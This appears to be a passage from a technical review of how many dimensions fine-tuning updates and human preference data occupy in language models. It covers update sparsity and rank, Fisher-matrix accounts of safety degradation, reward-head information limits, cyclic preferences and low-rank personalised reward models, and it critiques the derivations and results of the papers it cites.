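*A* changes only three of nine weights but has rank 3, because each changed weight connects a different input to a different output. Any change to the inputs therefore alters the result. *B* changes all nine weights but has rank 1, because it responds only to the sum of the inputs and adds the same amount to all three outputs. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing one weight in each row and column, only 0.02% of the weights, is enough for full rank. The share of weights that change therefore puts almost no limit on the number of directions.

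Training only the changed weights seems to be enough for the task. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run and froze every weight that had not changed in the first run, 94% of the final weights matched those of the unrestricted run, and the rest differed by less than 0.0001.

Much of the sparsity, however, comes from rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For one of the models, 96% of the weights were unchanged by this standard, but only 72% were unchanged at a tolerance a thousand times stricter. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the resulting changes disappear when the weights are rounded to 16 bits. A change has to be about 1/256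 of a weight's size to alter its 16-bit value. For a weight of 0.02 that is about 0.00008, while a typical step is about 0.000003. Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps add up, but a weight may need dozens of steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a test suited to 16-bit numbers and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same. When they raised the learning rate, the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. They also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. For a typical matrix in one layer, the sets of visibly changed weights had an overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give 0.43. They attribute this overlap to the pretrained network rather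 than to what it was trained to do in each run.

The update is also sparser when the training data are familiar. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left about 81% of the weights unchanged in a model that had already trained on similar text, but only about 7% in models that had not. Like the intrinsic dimension, the share of changed weights seems to reflect how far training has to move the model.

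### A few strong directions and a long tail

"Nearly full-rank" is also misleading, because rank counts a very weak direction the same as a very strong one. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. If one singular value is 10 and ninety-nine others are 1, the rank is 100. Stable rank instead divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, which here gives 199/100, or about 2.

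Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, calculated both kinds of measure for the same updates and compared them with random matrices. In a model with half a billion weights, 97% of the directions in a supervised update were at least 1% as strong as the strongest, close to the 99.6% for noise. But the update's stable rank was only 9.7% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise, which means the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

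Altaf then ran the null comparison that matters most for human values. One DPO run trained on preference pairs with their original labels. Another used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the response labelled as better 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is near chance. Yet the two updates had almost identical stable ranks, 5.3% and 5.5%. Training on text with scrambled word order produced an even more concentrated update. The model was small and its preference learning was fairly weak, but the results show that preference training can produce a concentrated update even when the model learns no preferences.

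In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction in the training update to each weight matrix, enlarged it to the size of the whole update and added it to the original model. When the update came from reinforcement learning, the resulting models scored on average about 99% as well as the fully trained ones on reasoning tests. Updates from supervised training did not show this pattern.

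Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering 99% of the gains, but their measure is a ratio of final scores. If training raises a score from 60 to 80, the untrained model already scores 75% by that measure. "One direction" also means one per matrix. A large model has hundreds of these matrices, and specifying one direction in each takes thousands of numbers.

Reasoning is also only part of what these models do. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) reduced five models in the same way and tested them on safety. Four lost about four points each, with one falling from 77.4 to 73.2. The fifth gained 21 points, but it was the only one whose training had included supervised stages.

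Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve safety and general knowledge. Another possible explanation is that enlarging the strongest direction harms both. The model that scored 77.4 was apparently trained from a Qwen model that scored 78.3 without any update, so the weaker directions need not have added any safety. Either way, an update that is almost sufficient for mathematics can be noticeably worse in other areas.

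### A Fisher matrix for safe behaviour

Several studies have found that a small share of a model's weights matters far more to its safety behaviour than the rest. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher matrix to explain why fine-tuning on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken that behaviour.

They start from a model that they assume is already ideal and calculate its Fisher matrix *F* on safe replies. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ, the average log probability of the safe replies falls by approximately

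$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

A step along a stiff direction therefore has a far larger effect than an equal step along a sloppy one. Springer and colleagues define the alignment-sensitive subspace as the span of the *d* leading eigenvectors.

If a billion weights are changed at random, only a ten-millionth of the change's squared length would fall inside such a subspace with *d* = 100. The change may still do harm, because the expected loss from a random change depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues, and many small eigenvalues can have a large sum. Altaf added a random change, as large as the real post-training update, to a model with 0.6 billion weights, and its score on school-level mathematics fell from 59.5% to about 5%. The test measured mathematics rather than safety, and the change may have been too large for the quadratic formula to apply. Still,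 avoiding the leading directions clearly does not guarantee that a model will keep working.

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning drifts into the sensitive subspace even if it starts out avoiding it. Let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, *H* its matrix of second derivatives and *P* the projection onto the sensitive subspace. Their argument needs three conditions:

1. The sensitivity is low-rank. The *d*th eigenvalue of *F* is at least λ, and all the later ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
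2. Fine-tuning starts almost at right angles to the sensitive subspace, so that the length of *Pg* is at most ε.
3. The path bends towards the subspace, so that the length of *F*<sup>1/2</sup>*PHg* is at least γ.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let *x* be harmless, let *y* be sensitive with an eigenvalue of 100, and let the fine-tuning loss be −*x* − 0.2*xy*. At (0, 0) the loss falls only in the *x* direction, so training moves that way. As *x* grows, however, raising *y* also starts to reduce the loss. After a short time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about 0.1*t*². The damage to safety is then

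$$\tfrac12\times100\times(0.1t^2)^2=0.5\,t^4$$

The damage is 0.00005 at *t* = 0.1, 0.0008 at 0.2 and 0.0128 at 0.4, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues' general result is also a fourth-power law, with damage of at least about γ²*t*⁴/8 early in training. They offer this as an explanation for why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

The published proof doesn't establish that damage grows as *t*⁴. The damage is exactly quadratic in *y* in the two-weight example, but in a real network the quadratic formula has an error that can grow as the cube of the distance moved, and therefore as *t*³. Early in training, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴ (ten times larger at *t* = 0.1), so the error could cancel the predicted damage. A more careful proof might fix this. The experiments don't test the growth rate either, because they compare models after fine-tuning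 and don't track damage over time.

In those experiments, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on seven datasets. Another model then rated their replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. When all the weights could change, some of the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
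| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful replies | 3.98 | 4.51 |

They also put each weight change into the quadratic formula to get an overlap score. The score was generally higher for datasets that did more damage, including the medical advice, which contains no openly harmful requests. But it did not identify one damaging set of ordinary instructions, and it did not work clearly for LoRA. They report much lower scores for the harmless datasets, yet the mathematics problems made Qwen almost as harmful as the openly harmful data did. The score also rises with the size of the change in any given direction, so some of its success may reflect how far each dataset moved the weights.

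The theorems assume the first condition, low rank. Springer and colleagues tried to check it by calculating gradients on 100 safe replies, one weight matrix at a time, and found a few large eigenvalues followed by a sharp fall. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so it would look low-rank even if safety depended on a million directions. Bauer and colleagues used 15,000 gradients for a far smaller network.

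Springer and colleagues also derive low rank from the assumption that safety involves only a few dimensions of the network's internal activity. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns and activity confined to ten dimensions, their bound allows 20,480 sensitive directions. That is a small number compared with the matrix's 4.2 million weights, but still large in absolute terms. They did not repeat the measurement on ordinary replies. A hundred of those might produce the same curve, so the sharp fall may have nothing to do with safety.

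## Counting directions in preference comparisons

A linear reward head always scores texts along a single direction, so finding one preference direction there reveals nothing about people's preferences. The embedding that feeds the head can encode many more directions. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on reward models' embeddings to recognise six attributes, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For one reward model built on Llama 3, the classifier distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones 83% of the time. Accuracy was 77% on the embeddings of an ordinary Llama 3 chat model, so much of the distinction seems to have been encoded before reward training.

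A more useful count is the number of combinations of head weights that a set of comparisons can determine. We can get this number from the Fisher matrix, which for a reward head is simple enough to work out by hand.

### The Fisher matrix of a reward head

Let *z* be the embedding of the first response minus that of the second, and let *w* be the head's weights. The chance *p* of choosing the first response is the logistic function of *w*ᵀ*z*. If the rater chooses the first response, the derivative of the log probability with respect to the weights is (1 − *p*)*z*. If the rater chooses the second, it is −*pz*. Multiplying each derivative by itself and averaging over the two outcomes gives

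$$p(1-p)^2zz^{\top}+(1-p)p^2zz^{\top}=p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$$

Independent comparisons add up, which gives the formula that Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use to decide which pairs to show to raters:

$$F=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^{\top}$$

The table shows three comparisons for the rater with a weight of 2 on honesty and 1 on warmth. The last column is *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared length of *z*, the amount each comparison contributes to the sum of the eigenvalues.

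| Comparison | z | Score gap | p | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan replies | (1, −1) | 1 | 73% | 0.393 |
| One reply better on both counts | (3, 3) | 9 | 99.99% | 0.002 |
| More honest by 1, colder by 2 | (1, −2) | 0 | 50% | 1.250 |

Adding the three matrices gives

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.448&-0.696\\-0.696&1.198\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues of 1.61 and 0.033. The stiff direction is (0.51, −0.86), which trades honesty against warmth. The sloppy direction is (0.86, 0.51), which raises both weights.

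The second comparison contributes almost nothing, even though its replies differ the most, because its outcome is nearly certain. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. But near-even choices are the most informative only among pairs with the same *z*. Making the difference between replies larger in a fixed direction increases *zz*ᵀ but also pushes *p* towards 1, which shrinks *p*(1 − *p*). The product of the two is largest when the rater would choose the better reply about 92% of the time.

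Each comparison adds a matrix of rank 1, so *n* comparisons can't give *F* a rank above *n*. With a thousand comparisons and an embedding of 4,096 entries, at least 3,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero, however complicated the raters' values are. Asking a thousand people about the same pair gives a rank of at most 1, because every answer adds to the same direction.

The spectrum also depends on which comparisons the developer chose. If the second comparison is replaced by one in which a reply is better by only 0.3 on both counts, the smaller eigenvalue rises from 0.033 to 0.065, even though the rater's values have not changed. One of Shen and colleagues' methods makes use of this by picking the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of *F*. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so this favours batches in which no eigenvalue is very small. A developer who collects data this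 way will get a flatter spectrum from the same raters.

Real datasets differ in this respect too. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on the same frozen Llama embeddings, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They also calculated how much the training pairs vary along their weakest direction, relative to the variation in the test data:

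| Training data | Weakest direction (× 10⁻⁴) | Typical score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The weakest direction is about 18 times as strong in SHP as in PKU-SafeRLHF. The two datasets with the weakest coverage concentrate on safety, while the test covers general instructions. Coverage alone doesn't determine accuracy, since UltraFeedback, which has larger score gaps, gives higher accuracy than SHP. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than directly with people.

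### The spectrum of a head that has learned nothing

If every weight in the head is zero, *p* is one half for every pair and *F* is a quarter of the sum of *zz*ᵀ. This untrained head therefore already has a spectrum, which is the PCA spectrum of the embedding differences except that PCA first subtracts their average. Mao and colleagues found that text embeddings are themselves sloppy, so a reward head could well look sloppy before it is trained on any labels.

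Training can only lower these eigenvalues, because *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 1/4. It lowers them most where the outcome is most certain. For the four pairs in the original PCA example, the untrained head has an eigenvalue of 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). With weights of 2 and 1, these become 0.004 and 0.79, so a preference that nobody would dispute can become the sloppiest direction.

### PCA on 550,000 comparisons

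The best-known attempt to find many preference directions in comparison data is *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, by Luo, Yang and colleagues. They took about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and subtracted the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then ran PCA on the differences and used each component as a separate reward head. The embeddings came from two existing reward models and had 2,048 entries for Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama3-8B.

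They compared the leading components with an ordinary trained head on two tests. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RPR includes judgements by particular criteria such as humour. The table gives the accuracy of the best component in each case:

| | Gemma-2B, trained head | Gemma-2B, best component | Llama3-8B, trained head | Llama3-8B, best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 86.9% |
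| RewardBench safety | 75.9% | 74.5% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| RPR overall | 71.4% | 73.5% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| RPR user-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 89.9% |
| RPR humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 95.2% |

For both models, the first component was the best on both overall scores. Most of the components that did well on some attribute came before the fortieth. These results suggest but do not establish that human preferences have a few dozen directions, with a general sense of quality as the main one.

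Luo and colleagues support their method with a derivation meant to show why preference learning resembles PCA. The derivation has a sign error, and correcting it reverses the conclusion.

Let *m* be the average of the differences *z*, let *S* be the average of *zz*ᵀ, and let *c* be the strength of a penalty on large weights. Training maximises the average log probability of the observed choices minus *c* times the squared length of *w*. At the maximum, the average of (1 − *s*(*w*ᵀ*z*))*z* equals 2*cw*, where *s* is the logistic function. For small score gaps, 1 − *s*(*x*) is about 1/2 − *x*/4, so

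$$\frac{m}{2}-\frac{Sw}{4}-2cw=0$$

Luo and colleagues assume centred data, which removes *m*. They leave the factor in front of *Sw* as an unspecified constant and conclude that *w* is an eigenvector of *S*. But the constant is −1/4, so the eigenvalue would have to be −8*c*, which is impossible because the eigenvalues of *S* are variances and can't be negative. The only solution is therefore *w* = 0. This happens because subtracting the average difference between chosen and rejected responses removes the overall tendency that a linear head is supposed to learn. Zero is also the exact optimum for centred data, so the result doesn't depend on the approximation.

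They also consider weights of a fixed length, which rules out zero. Every eigenvector then satisfies the approximate equation, but the one that maximises the objective has the smallest variance, so PCA would rank it last.

Without centring, the equation has a sensible solution:

$$w=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14S+2cI\right)^{-1}m$$

The inverse divides the average difference along each direction by roughly the variance in that direction, so among directions with the same average difference, the head gives more weight to those with low variance. In the toy example, for the rater's expected choices on the four pairs, the average difference is 6.5 times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), but the variances are 9 and 1. With a negligible penalty, the formula gives weights of 0.80 and −0.13. These are poor estimates of the true weights, 2 and 1, because a score gap of 9 is far from small. They still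 give the loan choice a probability of 72%, close to the true 73%, while PCA's leading direction gives 50%.

PCA on these differences also barely depends on which responses people chose. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns *z* into −*z* but leaves *zz*ᵀ unchanged. Luo and colleagues used standard PCA software, which subtracts the average difference first, so the choices affect the components only through that average. If the average is small compared with the spread, one could find almost the same components without collecting any preferences.

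### What remains of the result

The accuracies were measured, so a faulty derivation doesn't invalidate them. But some are inflated because Luo and colleagues picked the best component for each attribute on the test data. They tried 50 components, each in both directions. If all 50 performed at chance, the best would typically score about 64% on a category with 80 items, and some RPR categories are hardly larger than that. Selection can't explain 96% on humour, but it could easily explain a lead of a point or two.

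The success of the first component is also less surprising because both embeddings came from models already trained to predict preferences. That training probably made good and bad responses differ strongly along the direction the models' heads use, and PCA may have rediscovered that direction.

A fairer test compares PCA components with random directions. Luo and colleagues gave both methods 100 heads and a few labelled examples of each attribute (5 for RPR and 15 for RewardBench), and weighted each head by how well it predicted those examples. The trained head got no such help. Where they tried two kinds of random direction, the table shows the better one:

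| | Trained head | Random directions | PCA components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Gemma-2B, RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama3-8B, RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model, RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model, RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

For Gemma-2B, random directions achieve about 70% of the improvement over the trained head. But the PCA components perform best in every row, including the rows for a chat model that was never turned into a reward model. So the directions along which paired responses differ most seem useful for recognising attributes such as humour.

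That finding is about responses more than values. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 100 heads, so about 50 components were enough for these tests. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the last components contain noise or subtle preferences. This is worth checking because, under the corrected formula, a direction with little variance can still get a large weight.

### How much information a label carries

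A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that a label mainly shows which response was preferred. A model has to infer the strength of the preference by combining many comparisons.

Suppose that even a perfect reward model could predict each choice only 75% of the time. Each label then carries at most 0.19 bits about the reward, and 550,000 labels carry at most about 13 kilobytes. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, so the comparisons can determine only a tiny part of what the network contains. But 13 kilobytes is about 25 bits for each of the head's 4,096 weights, so limited information doesn't by itself force the number of directions in the head to be small.

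Inattentive raters lower the limit further. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is how attentive the rater is, and η is the effect of a habit such as favouring the first reply. If the person asking for help with the loan had mentioned, several paragraphs earlier, that they sold their car last month, the invented car repair would be a terrible excuse. But raters who skimmed the prompt wouldn't notice, and they might choose the two replies about equally often.

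Under a Bradley-Terry model, this even split implies that the replies are equally good. Worse, the pair counts as maximally informative in the head's Fisher matrix, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at one half. In Xing's model, the information about the true difference is β²*p*(1 − *p*), which falls to zero as attention does. If β and Δ are both unknown, their Fisher matrix has rank 1, so no number of repeated labels can separate them.

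Comparisons need more labels when raters pay little attention, even if their level of attention is known. Under Xing's bound, deciding which of two replies is better with at most a 5% chance of error, when the true gap is 1, takes at least 4 labels at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1. A direction can therefore also look sloppy just because the raters were inattentive.

### Learning a reward in 200 directions

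Despite these limits, a reward model can sometimes learn from very few comparisons if training is confined to a small part of its weight space. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) adjusts only 200 numbers, which move all the weights of a small network along fixed directions, as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments. The method chooses these directions at random or derives them from the path the weights take during a short warm-up run. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the 200 numbers and its uncertainty about them, then uses that uncertainty to choose the next question.

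They tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, including robots that run, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes, with 60 questions per task. Overall, it predicted choices in held-out comparisons at least as well as four other ways of tracking uncertainty, and it was about five times as fast as training a group of separate networks.

Zhou and Biyik chose 200 as a setting, so it doesn't show that the rewards have 200 dimensions. Sixty answers can supply information along at most 60 directions, so at least 140 of the 200 depend on the method's starting assumptions and the warm-up. When they varied the subspace's size on one task, directions from the warm-up run worked better than random ones in small subspaces, but random ones did as well or better in larger subspaces. This is roughly what one would expect if performance depends on whether the subspace happens to reach a good region.

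The labels in the main experiments came from the benchmark's built-in reward formulas, with some simulated noise. When Zhou and Biyik switched to labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted choices well. They attribute this to workers wanting different things, which a method designed to learn one person's preferences can't represent. They are also unsure whether the approach would work for reward models as large as language models.

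### Preferences that run in circles

Every count so far is valid only if each response has a score. Scores can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so representing these takes extra dimensions of a different kind.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which pooled raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Each preference has log odds of log 2, so the log odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. With a scalar reward, the score gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. The best it can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50% every time, which loses 0.082 bits per comparison.

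Dong and colleagues argue that a richer embedding can increase the loss by exposing such circles. They split the loss into a part due to responses that the embedding can't tell apart and a part due to preferences that no score can fit. As the embedding gets richer, the first part shrinks and the second tends to grow. In experiments with ratings of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

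The split is correct, but it doesn't show that extra dimensions are harmful. A head never has to use the added detail, so the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons can't rise. In the example, merging A and C in the embedding also gives a prediction of 50% everywhere and the same loss of 0.082 bits. Separating them only moves the loss from one category to the other. If the total rises in an experiment, the cause must be how the rewards were fitted or restricted.

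Adding a second kind of term removes the loss. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each response an ordinary score and a position on a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere. On a circle, the extra term is proportional to the sine of the angle from one response to the other. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart makes each beat the next by the same amount, and multiplying the sine by 0.8 reproduces the two-to-one preferences.

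The separate score lets the model represent a fourth response that beats A, B and C. Positions on a circle alone can't represent this, because A, B and C would all have to lie in the same half of the circle, where they can't form a cycle. A model without a score needs at least four numbers per response to handle this case, while a model with a score and a position on a circle needs three. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the combined model improved modestly on earlier ones, by 1.23% in the example that Huang and colleagues highlight.

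Cycles also seem to be a small part of real preference data. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Each pair has its own log odds, which gives 74 dimensions. Scores for the 32 models account for 31 of them, since only differences between scores matter, and the other 43 are left for cycles. Those 43 dimensions held 4.2% of the squared size of the log odds, while sampling noise alone would have produced about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant, but using the best set of scores instead of the 74 separate log odds lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise.

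The votes combine many people and prompts, so these cycles may not reflect any one person's preferences. Pooling could also have hidden some cycles, because each item compared was a model's general performance rather than a single response. At least in this case, one score per model captures nearly all the information in the votes.

Small inconsistencies can still change a ranking. In an example from Xing, raters favour A over B and A over C with log odds of 0.1, and B over C with log odds of 0.5, perhaps because the flaw in C is easy to spot. The majority preferences all fit the order A, B, C. But if each pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. A returns to first place if the data contain more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, with those other two pairs equally common.

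Mixing several consistent orderings can also produce cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to choose between all pairs of 50 items, using several wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. One set of items came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. Even with the wording and order held fixed, the models' choices violated the consistency that any single noisy score would impose. One model would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

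Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of orderings and calculated an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. On the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 to 4.89 across the models. These numbers count orderings rather than directions, and a single ordering of 50 items already takes 49 numbers to describe. They may not be very informative about values either, because a high number can evidently come from unreliable knowledge. For OLMo 3 7B, the effective number was 2.43 on the dilemmas but 4.86 on questions about which of two American cities has more people, even though cities have only one true order by population.

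In *EigenBench* (2025), language models judge one another's answers against a written set of values. Each judge and each judged model is given a vector instead of a single score. *EigenBench* reports that two-dimensional vectors predicted held-out judgements nearly as well as vectors with the most dimensions it tried, though the latter often did slightly better.

Chawla and colleagues found an effective number of 2.57 for the human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas. Those answers came from many people, so the mixture could reflect disagreement between them even if each person had one consistent ordering.

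## How many dimensions separate one person's values from another's

To separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person, researchers need data that record who made each choice. Two public collections of chatbot conversations, PRISM and Community Alignment, include this information, and several groups have searched them for axes along which people differ. The most careful search found no axis that helped predict anyone's choices. Surveys and parliamentary votes yield a few axes, but these cover only the part of people's values on which they disagree.

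### Shared directions and personal weights

In the loan example, one rater has weights of 2 on honesty and 1 on warmth, and the other has 1 and 2. A developer could fit a separate reward head for each rater, but most people supply far too few comparisons to determine thousands of weights. Low-rank personalisation assumes instead that everyone's head is a mixture of the same *K* reward directions:

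$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V\,w_u$$

Here *e*(*x*, *y*) is the embedding of response *y* to prompt *x*, the *K* columns of *V* are the shared directions, and *w*ᵤ contains person *u*'s *K* weights. If the embedding has 4,096 entries and *K* is 8, everyone's choices together determine the 32,768 numbers in *V*, and each person adds only eight weights.

The low-rank assumption is attractive because it reduces the data needed. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, study a related model that predicts rewards from facts about the person, such as age and education. With 20 such facts and 4,096 embedding entries, a full table of interactions has 81,920 numbers, but a rank-3 table needs about 12,000. They prove that having fewer numbers to estimate improves the guarantee on what the system learns. The proof assumes low rank, so it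 isn't evidence of how many axes real people need.

The best-known method of this kind is LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, which builds on a frozen reward model (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so *K* shared directions allow at most *K* − 1 dimensions of disagreement. If the two raters' heads are the shared directions, everybody has to lie on the line segment between (2, 1) and (1, 2). For a new person, LoRe keeps the shared directions *V* fixed and fits only the weights, which takes a handful of comparisons.

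Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Each participant held about six conversations, some of them deliberately about personal values or controversial topics. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, against 62.5% for a single reward shared by everyone. This 8.5-point gain is surprisingly large, given that LoRe had fewer than four training examples per person on average.

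### Brackets around the rejected replies

At least some of that gain came from a bug in LoRe's public code. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code stored each chosen reply as ordinary text but each rejected reply as a list. The rejected replies reached the language model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the chosen reply without learning anything about preferences. The held-out data had the same formatting, so testing didn't expose the problem.

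When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way, the released code's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly level with the pretrained reward model. These figures come from running the released code, so the drop can't be subtracted from the published 71%. Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates the bug affected the published accuracies.

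*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also found little advantage for LoRe on PRISM, where it scored 60.0% against 60.1% for a single shared reward. The paper's own personalised method, which estimates each person's weights and the uncertainty in them, scored 61.8%. This small gain favours personalisation, but part of it may come from the training procedure. The same method scored 58.2%, below the shared reward, when it was trained without a loss function that discounts uncertain comparisons.

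### Separating the average from the deviations

A personalised model can beat the pretrained reward model without learning anything personal, because it also learns what the people in the dataset have in common. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, separates the two effects by splitting each person's weights into a shared part and a deviation:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$$

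In the loan example, the two raters' weights average (1.5, 1.5), and their deviations from that average are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The loan replies differ by (1, −1), so the average weights give a score gap of 0 and a prediction of 50%. The deviations add 1 to the gap for one rater and subtract 1 for the other, which restores the correct predictions of 73% and 27%. On the easy pairs, which differ by (3, 3), the deviations have no effect. Setting every deviation to zero after training and measuring the accuracy again shows how much the personal part contributed.

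The main test used Community Alignment, a dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It holds more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Eldagla and colleagues kept the English conversations and sampled 200 people with at least 50 usable pairs each. The median person had 225. They fitted their model five times at each of the ranks 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20.

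The base reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition raised that by 3.0 percentage points, and the whole gain came from the shared direction. The personal deviations contributed −0.07 ± 0.19 points. LoRe, fitted to the same corrected data, scored about 3 points below the base model at ranks of 5 and above. It predicted 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the new ones, which suggests that it had memorised individual comparisons.

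Several checks gave the same result. Removing the training penalty on large deviations did not help, and neither did restricting the test to the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 people, then tried to adapt it to the other 60. With five comparisons per new person, the adapted weights did about 1.2 points worse than the shared direction, and with 50 they were still no better. On PRISM, where the median person had only 15 pairs, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to somebody else.

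The margin of ±0.0019 covers variation between ranks and repeated runs, but not the uncertainty from sampling only 200 people. The total uncertainty in the deviations' true contribution is therefore larger than ±0.0019.

The shared direction is an example of sloppiness. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular. But their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and each predicted the second half's choices about equally well. Two groups of people can agree almost completely in their choices even when their fitted weights look quite different, so comparing people by their weights alone would overstate their disagreement.

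### How hard the planted tests were

Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find personal preferences by testing it on data to which they had added known preferences. In one test, they gave 60 simulated people likes and dislikes over ten qualities of a response, and all 60 judged responses from the same pool. In another, they took the real PRISM embeddings and added a strong signal along one direction, which half the people liked and half disliked.

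| | One direction for everyone | Each person's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 artificial people | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM embeddings, nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| PRISM embeddings, planted disagreement | 57% | 88% |

Across four runs on the artificial people, accuracy was on average 0.40 higher with a person's own direction than with another person's. On the real data, the difference was roughly zero. On PRISM, planting the disagreement raised the fitted model's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83 with the same 15 pairs per person. The method can therefore detect disagreement when it is present, and 15 pairs per person can be enough.

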